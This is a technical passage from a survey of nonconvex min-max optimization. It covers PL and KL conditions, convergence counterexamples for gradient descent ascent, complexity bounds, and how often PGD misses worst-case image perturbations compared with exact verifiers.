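The paper's other application, imitation learning for a linear system, is nonconvex. A controller sets the control to $-K$ times the system's current state, and its cost is quadratic in the states and controls, with weights $Q$ and $R$. The learner observes an expert's behaviour but does not know these weights. The learner chooses $K$, and an adversary chooses $Q$ and $R$ to maximize the learner's cost minus the expert's cost, minus a strongly convex penalty on $Q$ and $R$.

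The cost is nonconvex in $K$, but Fazel and colleagues showed earlier that it satisfies the PL condition. For a fixed $K$, the cost is linear in $Q$ and $R$, so subtracting the penalty makes the inner problem strongly concave. Only the learner's problem is nonconvex, so the example is not evidence that gradient ascent can solve a nonconcave inner problem.

It also only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, and the cost is infinite for any $K$ that fails to stabilize the system, so $f$ is not smooth over the whole space. In experiments with up to 30 state variables and 20 controls, variance-reduced descent ascent clearly outperformed the plain method.

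### Testing the list of further examples

Yang and colleagues list further possible examples from adversarial learning, robust phase retrieval and robust control, but the works they cite for these are about minimization. For adversarial learning, they cite the theorem by Du, Lee and colleagues on training the weights of wide networks, which involves no adversary. For phase retrieval, they cite the landscape analysis by Sun, Qu and Wright, although smooth phase-retrieval losses fail the PL condition at the origin. For robust control, they cite the result of Fazel and colleagues that they also use for imitation learning, which covers only the minimizing side.

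Later papers omit the word "potentially". Chen, Yao and Luo write that researchers have successfully used the PL condition to analyze overparameterized networks and robust phase retrieval. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, give a similar list. For networks, the claim is defensible if it refers to PL\*, which holds in a region around the starting weights. But it does not show that any min-max problem satisfies a two-sided condition.

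*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) establishes a two-sided PL condition for some games between two neural networks. Both networks are trained, and each has one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The objective must be strongly convex in the minimizing network's outputs and strongly concave in the maximizing network's outputs, and the interaction between the two must be bilinear. Each player's PL constant is then the curvature in its outputs times $\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

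As in the theory of wide networks, this singular value is positive near a random start but could fall to zero during training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use the linear rate of Yang and colleagues to bound the length of the training path. If the networks are wide enough, the path stays in the region where the condition holds, and alternating descent ascent converges at a linear rate with high probability. The required width is of order $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ input dimensions, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the curvature. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 100$, with all other factors set to 1, that is 10 million neurons per network.

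They also prove a result for players who choose the inputs of fixed networks, as an attacker on an image classifier does. The theorem assumes that the networks have random weights and that the objective includes a term making it strongly concave in the outputs of the maximizing player's network. An attacker usually maximizes a loss such as cross-entropy, which is convex in the classifier's outputs, so the result does not carry over to ordinary attacks on trained classifiers.

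### A flow that circles forever

It would be natural to conclude that gradient descent ascent always converges under the two-sided PL condition. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, gives a counterexample in two variables. It concerns the flow

$$\dot x = -\partial_x f, \qquad \dot y = \partial_y f ,$$

which is the limit of descent ascent with equal and infinitely small step sizes. Mourrat's function is smooth, satisfies the two-sided PL condition and has a single stationary point, a saddle point at the origin. Yet from an open set of starting points, the flow circles the origin forever.

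The simplest circling flow comes from $f = xy$, for which $\dot x = -y$ and $\dot y = x$. Adding some curvature makes the flow spiral inward. Near the origin, Mourrat's function is

$$f(x,y) = \frac{\gamma}{2}x^2 + xy - \frac{\gamma}{2}y^2, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.2531,$$

and the flow does converge from there. Farther out, Mourrat bends the function so that

$$E = 3x^4 + 4x^3y + 6x^2y^2 - 4xy^3 + 3y^4$$

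stays constant along the flow. The curves of constant $E$ are closed loops around the origin, so the flow returns to its starting point again and again.

The PL condition permits this because it requires the right curvature only where a player is at its best response. Elsewhere $f$ can curve the wrong way, which pushes nearby paths apart. On Mourrat's loops this effect exactly cancels the inward pull. Strong convexity in $x$ and strong concavity in $y$ together would rule out such regions, but strong convexity in $x$ alone does not. Mourrat modifies the example to be strongly convex in $x$ and PL in $y$, and the flow still circles.

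Mourrat's function does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the theorem requires very different step sizes. By the formula near the origin, the function's PL constants are at most 0.2531 and its smoothness constant is at least 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 3.95. The theorem therefore requires an ascent step size at least 280 times the descent step size, whereas Mourrat's flow moves both variables at the same speed. Yang and colleagues had already observed that the method may fail to reach a saddle point when the step sizes are equal, even if they are small.

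Under the two-sided PL condition, the plain flow with equal speeds does converge if the players influence each other weakly enough. Garg and Baranwal prove this when the mixed second derivative $\partial_x\partial_y f$ stays below $\mu/2$ in size, where $\mu$ is the smaller PL constant. In Mourrat's example, this derivative is 1 near the origin, about eight times the limit.

A linear rate also depends on the players being opponents. Chao and Etesami study games in which each player's objective satisfies the PL condition in that player's own variable. In one of their examples, two players both minimize

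$$(x_1+x_2)^2 + e^{-1/(x_1-x_2)^2} .$$

The function is steep when one player moves alone, but to reach the minimum the players must move together along a valley floor that is almost flat near the origin. Updating one randomly chosen player at a time converged more slowly than any linear rate, but removing the exponential term made the convergence linear.

Mourrat's result covers only continuous time. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, constructs a related cycle for discrete gradient steps, in problems where only the inner maximization has to satisfy the PL condition. If the ratio of ascent to descent step size is below a small constant times $\kappa^2$, there is a problem on which the method never approaches a stationary point of $\Phi$, even with exact gradients. Here $\Phi$ is a strongly convex quadratic, so gradient descent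 would solve the problem easily if the inner maximization were exact. But $f$ is linear in $x$ for each fixed $y$, so it generally has no minimum in $x$. The construction therefore doesn't settle whether the two-sided condition would permit a smaller ratio.

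## Minimax theory that assumes the PL condition for the inner problem

The linear rate for robust least squares needed a PL condition for both players. A network's training loss does not satisfy this condition over all its weights, so most theory about robust training drops it for the outer problem. The loss $f(x, y)$ may depend on $x$ in any smooth way, and only the inner maximization must satisfy the PL condition. The guarantee is also weaker, because these theorems show only that the algorithm finds a point where the gradient of the value function $\Phi$ is small.

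### Descent with a max-oracle

GDmax is the simplest method in this family. Each iteration uses a max-oracle to find a $\hat y$ that approximately maximizes $f(x, \cdot)$ at the current $x$, then updates $x$ with one descent step along $-\nabla_x f(x, \hat y)$.

A small gradient is a poor target if $\Phi$ has kinks. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, give the example $f(x,y) = (2y-1)x$ with $y$ between 0 and 1. The inner problem is linear, but $\Phi(x) = |x|$, whose slope has size 1 arbitrarily close to the minimum. Jin and colleagues therefore measure progress on a smoothed version of $\Phi$, the Moreau envelope:

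$$\Phi_{1/2\ell}(x) = \min_{x'}\; \Phi(x') + \ell\,\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

If its gradient at $x$ has norm at most $\varepsilon$, then some point within $\varepsilon/(2\ell)$ of $x$ is nearly stationary for $\Phi$ itself.

To bring the squared gradient down to $\varepsilon^2$, split this budget equally between the two terms of their bound from the first section, the one that shrinks over $T$ cycles and the floor of $4\ell\zeta$. With the best step size, this gives

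$$\zeta = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\ell}, \qquad T \approx \frac{64\,\ell L^2\Delta}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $L$ bounds how fast $f$ changes with $x$, and $\Delta$ is the initial gap between the envelope and the minimum of $\Phi$. For $\ell = 10$, $L = \Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 64 billion oracle calls, each accurate to about one millionth. If $f$ is concave in $y$, gradient ascent needs on the order of $1/\zeta$ steps per call, so the total grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$.

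### Ascent steps in place of the oracle

*Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Sanjabi, Razaviyayn and Lee, 2018) replaces the oracle with $K$ steps of gradient ascent. It assumes that $f$ satisfies the PL condition in $y$ for every fixed $x$, with the same constant $\mu$. This one-sided condition makes the ascent converge linearly and makes $\Phi$ differentiable.

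The reason is that a point with a small inner error must lie close to a maximizer. Let $g = f^* - f$ be the gap to the maximum, and let $y$ follow the gradient continuously, so that its speed is $\|\nabla f\|$. By the PL condition,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sqrt g = -\frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{2\sqrt g} \le -\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{2}}\;\|\nabla f\| .$$

The path to the maximum therefore has length at most $\sqrt{2g/\mu}$. A point with inner error $\zeta$ lies within $\sqrt{2\zeta/\mu}$ of some maximizer, a property called quadratic growth.

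Now move $x$ by a distance $s$. At a former maximizer, the gradient in $y$ is now at most $\ell s$, so by the PL condition the gap is at most $\ell^2s^2/(2\mu)$. By quadratic growth, a new maximizer lies within $\kappa s$. Maximizers therefore cannot jump, as they do in the example with $|x|$. It follows that $\Phi$ is differentiable, with

$$\nabla\Phi(x) = \nabla_x f(x, y^*) \quad\text{for every maximizer } y^*,$$

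and that its smoothness constant is at most $\ell(1+\kappa)$. The classical version of this formula, Danskin's theorem, requires a unique maximizer. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that under the PL condition it holds even when there are many.

Each cycle of the multi-step method takes $K$ ascent steps of size $1/\ell$, starting from the previous cycle's $y$, and then one descent step of size $1/(\ell(1+\kappa))$. The descent steps are gradient descent on $\Phi$ with a small error in the gradient.

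### How inner error reaches the outer gradient

Since $\nabla_x f$ changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved in $y$, quadratic growth gives

$$\|\nabla_x f(x,\hat y) - \nabla\Phi(x)\| \le \ell\,\sqrt{\frac{2\zeta}{\mu}} .$$

Because the bound on the gradient error scales with the square root of the inner error $\zeta$, a small gradient error requires a much smaller $\zeta$. With $\ell = 10$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so that $\kappa = 100$, guaranteeing a gradient error of at most 0.01 requires $\zeta$ to be at most $5\times10^{-8}$. From a starting gap of 1, the linear rate guarantees this after 1,673 ascent steps. Each further tenfold reduction of the gradient error requires a hundredfold reduction of $\zeta$, which takes another 458 steps. If the inner error fell like $1/K$ instead, reaching $5\times10^{-8}$ would take 20 million steps.

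The bound can hold with equality. For $f(x,y) = 10xy - 0.05y^2$, an inner error of $\zeta$ produces a gradient error of exactly $10\sqrt{20\zeta}$. An inner error of only 0.001 therefore produces a gradient error of about 1.4, so someone who judges the inner loop by its loss alone could easily stop too early.

These errors do not accumulate over the cycles. If every gradient error is at most $\delta$, the average of $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ over $T$ cycles is at most

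$$\delta^2 + \frac{2\,\ell(1+\kappa)\,\Delta}{T},$$

where $\Delta$ is now the initial gap of $\Phi$ to its own minimum. Sanjabi and colleagues choose $\delta = \varepsilon/4$ and $T = 18\,\ell(1+\kappa)\Delta/\varepsilon^2$, and at least one iterate then has a gradient of at most $5\varepsilon/12$. In the example, with $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\Delta = 1$, that is 11.4 million cycles of 1,673 ascent steps, or 19 billion steps in total.

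Reusing the previous $y$ saves some of this work. Near the end, when the outer gradient is about 0.03, $x$ moves so little that 525 ascent steps per cycle are enough.

The published proof contains a small error. Sanjabi and colleagues state quadratic growth with a constant four times too large, and Nouiehed and colleagues repeat the mistake. The function $-\mu y^2/2$ is a counterexample to the stated bound. Correcting the constant adds about $0.7\kappa$ ascent steps to each cycle, or 69 in the example, and does not change the rate.

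Nouiehed and colleagues support the PL assumption by citing the same proofs for wide networks and phase retrieval as Yang and colleagues, but those proofs do not establish the condition on the whole space. The one min-max example that Nouiehed and colleagues work through is the imitation-learning problem from the previous section with the order of the players reversed, so the inner player is the controller, whose problem is nonconvex but PL. The theorem covers this example, but the controller is the learner, so the example does not show that an adversary's problem satisfies the condition.

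### What each assumption costs

The $1/\varepsilon^2$ in these bounds cannot be improved. A loss that does not depend on $y$ satisfies the PL condition trivially, and minimizing it is ordinary nonconvex minimization, for which $1/\varepsilon^2$ is optimal. The open question was how the number of gradient steps depends on $\kappa$. The multi-step method needs about $\kappa$ times as many cycles as it would for a function with smoothness constant $\ell$, and each cycle takes about $\kappa$ ascent steps, so the total number of steps grows like $\kappa^2$.

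A smoothed version of descent ascent, which ties $x$ to a slowly moving anchor, reduces this to $\kappa$. In August 2026, Pan and Li proved that no deterministic method using only function values and gradients can do better in the worst case. Such a method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\ell\,\Delta\,\kappa}{\varepsilon^2}$$

gradient evaluations, provided that $\kappa$ exceeds some constant and $\varepsilon^2$ is small compared with $\ell\Delta$.

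The hard problem behind the lower bound is a chain of about $\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ outer variables. The gradient with respect to the next outer variable stays at zero until the method has worked through a chain of $N$ inner variables, one at a time. The problem's smoothness constant does not depend on $N$, and its PL constant is of order $1/N$, so $N$ can be as large as a constant times $\kappa$. Multiplying the lengths of the two chains gives a lower bound of order $\kappa\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$.

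Such long inner chains cannot occur under strong concavity, because accelerated ascent solves a strongly concave problem in about $\sqrt\kappa$ steps, up to logarithms. The best methods for the strongly concave case need about $\sqrt\kappa\,\ell\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ gradients, and a matching lower bound holds for broad classes of methods. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$, assuming only the PL condition raises the worst-case number of gradients a hundredfold, though papers often present it as a generalization of strong concavity that has no drawback.

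*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves a lower bound of order $\ell^2D\Delta/\varepsilon^3$ for inner problems that are merely concave on a bounded set of diameter $D$. The bound covers deterministic methods that change a coordinate only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry there, and the best known methods match it up to a logarithmic factor. One explanation for the exponent comes from subtracting a quadratic in $y$ with curvature of order $\varepsilon^2/(\ell D^2)$. This changes $\Phi$ by only about $\varepsilon^2/\ell$ and makes the inner problem strongly concave with $\sqrt\kappa$ of order $\ell D/\varepsilon$. The same approach fails for nonconcave inner problems, because subtracting a quadratic with slight curvature from a function with several peaks leaves the peaks in place.

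The table sets $\ell$, $\Delta$, $D$ and $L$ to 1 and drops logarithms from the total costs.

| Condition on the inner problem | Inner steps to reach error $\zeta$ | Total cost, simple nested method | Total cost, best method | Worst-case lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concavity | $\kappa\log(1/\zeta)$ | $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sqrt\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ |
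| PL, unconstrained | $\kappa\log(1/\zeta)$ | $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Concavity, bounded set | $1/\zeta$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Abstract max-oracle | unspecified | $1/\varepsilon^4$ oracle calls | depends on the oracle | depends on the oracle |

With $\kappa = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best methods need about 100,000 gradient evaluations under strong concavity and a million under either the PL condition or concavity alone. Once $\kappa$ exceeds about $1/\varepsilon$, the PL guarantee is weaker than the one for concave problems.

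Nested loops may also be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues analyse a method that alternates single descent and ascent steps, with an ascent step size about $\kappa^2$ times the descent step size. They prove that it needs on the order of $\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations under strong concavity. They also trained classifiers on three image datasets, using a penalty that makes the inner problem strongly concave. With a step size ratio of 20, the single-step method reached higher test accuracy than a nested method with 20 ascent steps per cycle, given the same time.

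### A stationary point of the outer problem

Solving the inner problem globally does not guarantee a global solution to the outer one. For $f(x,y) = h(x) - (y-x)^2$, a single ascent step finds the exact inner maximum and $\Phi = h$, so descent can still end at a poor local minimum if $h$ has one. Lin and colleagues note that minimizing $\Phi$ globally is NP-hard even if $f$ is concave in $y$.

A robust classifier can get stuck in the same way. One example is a two-layer network with tanh activations, all weights equal to zero, and an output bias that fits the average label. Its output does not depend on the image, so no perturbation changes the loss and the inner error is zero. The gradient in the weights is also zero, because the first layer's gradient is multiplied by the second layer's weights and the second layer's gradient by the hidden activations, all of which are zero. This network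 meets the theorem's criterion, although it does no better than guessing. Gradient descent would rarely end at exactly this point, but the guarantee does not exclude it.

The theorems also guarantee only that some iterate, or a randomly chosen one on average, is nearly stationary. The last iterate may not be. If the inner error is known to be small, $\nabla_x f(x,\hat y)$ can be used to identify a good iterate, but otherwise it can be misleading. According to Lin and colleagues, the gradient of $\Phi$ may still be about $\kappa\varepsilon$ when both partial gradients are at most $\varepsilon$, even if $f$ is strongly concave in $y$.

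### Why constraints change the problem

Nouiehed and colleagues define PL games only for an inner player who can choose any $y$ in the whole space. Their proof uses $\nabla_y f = 0$ at the maximizer, so it fails when each pixel change is capped, because the gradient can be nonzero at a maximizer on the boundary of the allowed set.

A more serious difficulty is that the PL condition does not survive restriction. A concave function stays concave on any convex subset, which is why theorems for concave problems allow constraints. But a PL function can acquire spurious maxima. Suppose an attacker controls two pixel changes, $u$ and $v$, and the loss is

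$$f(u,v) = -u^2 - \bigl(v - 3\cos(u-0.2)\bigr)^2 .$$

This function satisfies the PL condition on the whole plane with $\mu \approx 0.18$, and its only stationary point is the global maximum. If the second pixel cannot change ($v = 0$) and the first is limited to $|u| \le 2$, the loss has a global maximum of −1.69 at $u = -1.23$ and a spurious maximum of −2.82 at $u = 1.59$. Ascent cannot follow the ridge from one side to the other because $v$ is fixed. Checking the PL condition without constraints therefore does not rule out spurious maxima in the constrained problem.

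In their experiment on robust networks, Nouiehed and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the inner problem. For each training image they compute ten perturbed copies, each from an attack aimed at one label, and let the adversary choose a mixture of them. The expected loss is linear in the mixture weights, so the theory for concave problems applies. Their network classified 94.2% of test images correctly under a strong PGD attack with perturbations capped at 0.4, about the same as the best earlier method. But the theory covers only the choice among the ten copies and does not bound how far each copy is from the worst perturbation.

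The inner problem is easier when the set of allowed $y$ is very small. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) replaces $f$ by its linear approximation in $y$, which an algorithm can maximize efficiently over a convex set. A nearly stationary point of the approximate problem is nearly stationary for the original one if the diameter of the set is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. With a quadratic approximation, the diameter can be as large as order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

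They mention adversarial attacks as an application, since attacks have to be small to stay undetected. But a cap of 0.03 on each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image allows perturbations up to 3.3 apart in Euclidean distance. At that distance, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss would have to be extremely smooth for the theorem to apply.

### Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz conditions

Another approach modifies the inequality. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition replaces the square root implicit in the PL condition with a general exponent $\theta$ and can take constraints into account. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, assume that

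$$\operatorname{dist}\bigl(\nabla_y f(x,y),\, N(y)\bigr) \ge C\,\bigl(\Phi(x) - f(x,y)\bigr)^\theta$$

for all allowed $x$ and $y$. Here $N(y)$ is the normal cone, which contains the outward directions that the constraint blocks at $y$. Inside the set it contains only zero, and the left-hand side is then the gradient norm. The PL condition is the unconstrained case with $\theta = 1/2$ and $C = \sqrt{2\mu}$.

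The exponent $\theta$ determines the inner rate because each ascent step increases the objective by an amount proportional to the gap raised to the power $2\theta$. The rate is linear for $\theta = 1/2$, which is the PL case, while the error falls like $1/K^2$ for $\theta = 3/4$ and $1/K$ for $\theta = 1$. Every concave function on a set of diameter $D$ satisfies the condition with $\theta = 1$ and $C = 1/D$, so the family also covers the concave case.

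For a dataset of $N$ examples, Khan and Xu's method needs about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^{\max(4\theta,\,2)}$ gradients of individual examples to make both players' gradients small, ignoring the components that constraints block. Earlier work under a KL condition used full gradients and needed $N$ in place of $\sqrt N$. With 60,000 examples, Khan and Xu's method needs about 245 times fewer gradients.

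The condition still has to hold at every allowed $y$. At a spurious maximum, the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side is positive, so the two-pixel example violates the condition for every $\theta$ and $C$. This version allows constraints but still assumes that every stopping point of projected ascent is a global maximum.

### A region that shrinks near the solution

Lu and Wang (2025), in a paper on minimax problems with a local KL condition, do allow spurious maxima. They require the KL inequality only for values of $y$ that are already near the top:

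$$0 < \Phi(x) - f(x,y) \le \gamma\, s(x)^\sigma ,$$

where $s(x)$ is the size of the outer gradient, and $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are positive constants. As $x$ approaches a stationary point, $s(x)$ tends to zero and the region shrinks.

In their example, $x$ lies between 1 and 2, $y$ lies between −1 and 1, and the inner player maximizes

$$x(1-y^2)^3 - (1-y^2)^2 .$$

The global maximum is $x-1$, at $y = 0$, and there are spurious maxima of 0 at $y = \pm1$. With the terms that depend only on $x$, the worst-case loss is $(x-1)^2/2 - 1$, so the outer solution is $x = 1$, where all three maxima are equal. The KL inequality holds for $y$ within $(x-1)/2$ of the global maximum, which is 0.5 at $x = 2$ and 0.005 at $x = 1.01$. Ascent with small steps from a uniformly random $y$ finds the global maximum 82% of the time at $x = 2$ and 58% near $x = 1$.

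Lu and Wang's method therefore follows a known maximum instead of searching for one. It starts from a $y$ whose inner error is at most $\gamma\varepsilon^\sigma/2$ and limits each outer step so that the error can grow by at most the same amount. This keeps $y$ inside the region, and ascent then reduces the error again. With $\theta = 1/2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the total complexity is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. In robust training, the starting condition would require a perturbation of every training image that is close to the global worst case. Lu and Wang suggest choosing a starting $x$ for which the inner problem is easy, for example concave.

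Following one peak works only while it remains the highest, and outer minimization lowers the highest peak, often until a second one is equally high. In the example above, the outer slope vanishes exactly where the peaks tie, as the condition requires. If the peaks' heights cross at an angle, the outer slope stays large while the height difference shrinks to zero, so the region eventually includes a spurious peak and the condition fails.

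A problem from Ostrovskii and colleagues illustrates this. The goal is to choose $x$ to minimize the maximum of $xy - y^3/3$ over $y$ between −2 and 2. For $x$ between 0 and 4, one peak is at $y = \sqrt x$, with height $\tfrac23x^{3/2}$, and the other is at $y = -2$, with height $\tfrac83 - 2x$. The heights are equal at $x = 1$, which is the solution, with a worst-case loss of 2/3.

Suppose multi-step descent ascent starts at $x = 2$ and $y = \sqrt2$, and runs each inner loop until ascent stops. It follows the first peak downhill past $x = 1$ to $x = 0$, where its estimate of the worst-case loss is 0 but the true value is 8/3. When $x$ becomes slightly negative, the first peak disappears and $y$ moves to −2. Then $x$ increases until it passes 4, where the second peak disappears and $y$ returns to the first. This cycle repeats, so the method never settles at the solution.

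Lu and Wang's experiments may show a milder form of this problem. They minimized over 100 to 300 variables against an adversary whose problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems, each of which can have several peaks. This let them check the inner error with a global search, which is rarely possible in robust learning. With 100 or 200 outer variables, the final inner error averaged between 0.3 and 0.8, on losses between about −220 and −840. That is small in relative terms, but if the theorem had applied, the error would have stayed below 0.0032 for the parameters they chose. They selected most of these parameters empirically and had only numerical evidence for the KL condition. One plausible explanation for the larger error is that $y$ stayed on a peak that was no longer the highest in some of the one-dimensional problems.

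The first paper covers simple constraints such as pixel caps, where projection is easy. *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (Lu and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to inner constraints of the form $c(y) \le 0$, where $c$ is smooth and possibly nonconvex. Its method replaces each constraint with a convex quadratic constraint that is at least as strict, built around the current point, and solves a sequence of convex problems. The outer iteration count and the gradient count keep the same order, but the local KL condition now applies to an enlarged problem that includes the point around which the method builds the quadratic.

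They also explain that the theorem's uniformity requirement is hard to verify. A very broad class of functions satisfies a local KL inequality for each fixed $x$, with constants that may depend on $x$, but the theorem needs the same exponent and constant for every $x$, and a region that does not shrink too fast. Without that uniformity, they write, it may be difficult to develop a gradient-based method with an attractive guarantee.

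## Worst-case perturbations of images: what gradient ascent finds

The minimax theorems assume that gradient ascent can solve the inner maximization problem. Researchers can test this assumption on image classifiers, because for small networks exact methods can determine whether a harmful perturbation exists.

As in the first section, the adversary picks a change $y$ to the pixels of an image $z$ to maximize a fixed classifier's loss $f(y)$, and no pixel may move by more than $\rho$. The usual form of PGD for this problem is

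$$y_{k+1} = \Pi\bigl(y_k + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(y_k))\bigr),$$

where $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel change beyond the cap back to $\pm\rho$. Among all steps that change no pixel by more than $\eta$, this one increases a linear approximation of the loss the most. If the loss were exactly linear, PGD would push every pixel to its cap in the right direction and stop at the global maximum. In a real network the signs can change along the way, and ascent can stop at a spurious maximum.

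### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the problem looked surprisingly easy, though they noted that one would expect such a problem to be intractable. For each of two datasets, MNIST (28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, which had learned from images that PGD perturbed during training.

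They first plotted 20 runs of PGD around single test images, each from a random point in the allowed set. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five images from each dataset and started 100,000 runs around each one. The final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers for both kinds of network, but were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

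The end points were far apart, with about the same distance between two of them as between two random points in the allowed set, and their directions from the original image were nearly perpendicular. The loss was convex along the straight line between two end points, dropping by a constant factor in the middle but staying well above the loss at a random point. PGD had therefore found many separate local maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much better ones, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

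Their accuracy figures show that one short run of gradient ascent was not always enough. When each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.3, their adversarially trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of test images correctly after one run of 40 steps, but only 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. On a test set of 10,000 images, the single run therefore missed at least 390 that could be changed to fool the network.

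### Why a tight cluster is weak evidence

If 100,000 random starts produce no outlier, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to a higher maximum. A higher maximum could still exist, even if gradient ascent would reach it from a region that is wide in every pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box that spans 97% of the allowed range in each one contains only about one random start in 23 billion.

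A simple function reproduces most of what Mądry and colleagues observed, even though the runs all end far below the global maximum. Measure each pixel change in units of the cap, and average the parabola from the first section over all pixels:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{784}\sum_{i=1}^{784}(y_i + 0.2)^2, \qquad -1 \le y_i \le 1 .$$

From a random start, each pixel moves to 1 with probability 0.6 and to −1 with probability 0.4. The final loss averages 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.014, so almost all of 100,000 runs would end between 1.05 and 1.19. The global maximum is 1.44, and a random start reaches it with probability about $10^{-174}$. Two typical end points are 88° apart as seen from the original image. The loss is convex along the line between them and falls to about 0.64 in the middle, compared with 0.37 at a random point.

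The values cluster because each is an average over many pixels, most of which PGD gets right. A single run started from the unperturbed image, $y = 0$, would find the global maximum immediately. The function shows that similar final values do not prove that the inner error is small, although it is not a model of real networks, which combine pixels in far more complicated ways.

### Checking PGD against exact answers

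An exact verifier either finds a perturbation that changes the label or proves that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this for networks made of ReLU units, which turn an input $v$ into $h = \max(0, v)$. Suppose that $v$ can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$ under the allowed perturbations. They describe the unit by linear constraints and a switch $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

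$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le v - l(1-a).$$

The constraints force $h = v$ if $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ if $a = 0$. The whole network then becomes a mixed-integer program. A solver tries both settings of a switch where necessary and discards every branch in which its bounds rule out a misclassification.

A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no switch. In one convolutional network with 4,804 units, only 121 on average needed one at a cap of 0.1. That still allows $2^{121}$ combinations, but the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching, and the average image took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network of the same design needed 546 switches and took 136 seconds per image. The solver had a time limit of 20 minutes per image.

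The table compares the errors that PGD and the solver found on MNIST. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. All figures except the cap are percentages of the test set.

| Network and training | Cap | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | Error found by solver | Missed by PGD | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
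| Convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 3.09 | 0 |
| Convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 9.76 | 0 |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 0.11 | 3.00 |
| Fully connected, certified | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36 | 2.85 | 16.45 |

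"Missed by PGD" counts definite failures, where the solver found a misclassified image within the cap. "Undecided" counts images for which the solver ran out of time, so PGD's result may have been correct. The gap between accuracy under PGD and verified accuracy includes both groups. In the last row, treating that gap as PGD's failure rate would give 19.3%, although only 2.85% is proven.

PGD looks accurate at a cap of 0.1 and poor at 0.4. The contrast is sharper without the images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, which require no search. Among the remaining vulnerable images, PGD missed about 11% at 0.1 and 43% at 0.4. The cap may not be the only cause, because the four convolutional networks with certified training also differ in their weights. The average number of switches rose only from 121 to 173, which suggests that a few bends in the network can be enough to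 make gradient ascent fail.

Tjeng and colleagues also examined which images PGD missed when given one random start per image. PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest misclassified image was close to the original, but succeeded far less often when it was just inside the cap. They expect that in the latter case, ascent leads to a misclassification from only a small region of starting points. They note that a network could therefore look robust simply because its nearest errors all lie just inside the cap.

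With more computation, gradient ascent misses fewer worst-case perturbations, but it still misses some. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight for which 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts found no misclassification at a cap of 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network read it as a two. Such misses were rare across the test set. For the paper's own certified network at the same cap, PGD with this larger budget found an error rate of 2.11%, and the verified upper limit was 2.23%. That limit counts undecided images as errors, so the true difference may be smaller.

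### Verification since 2025

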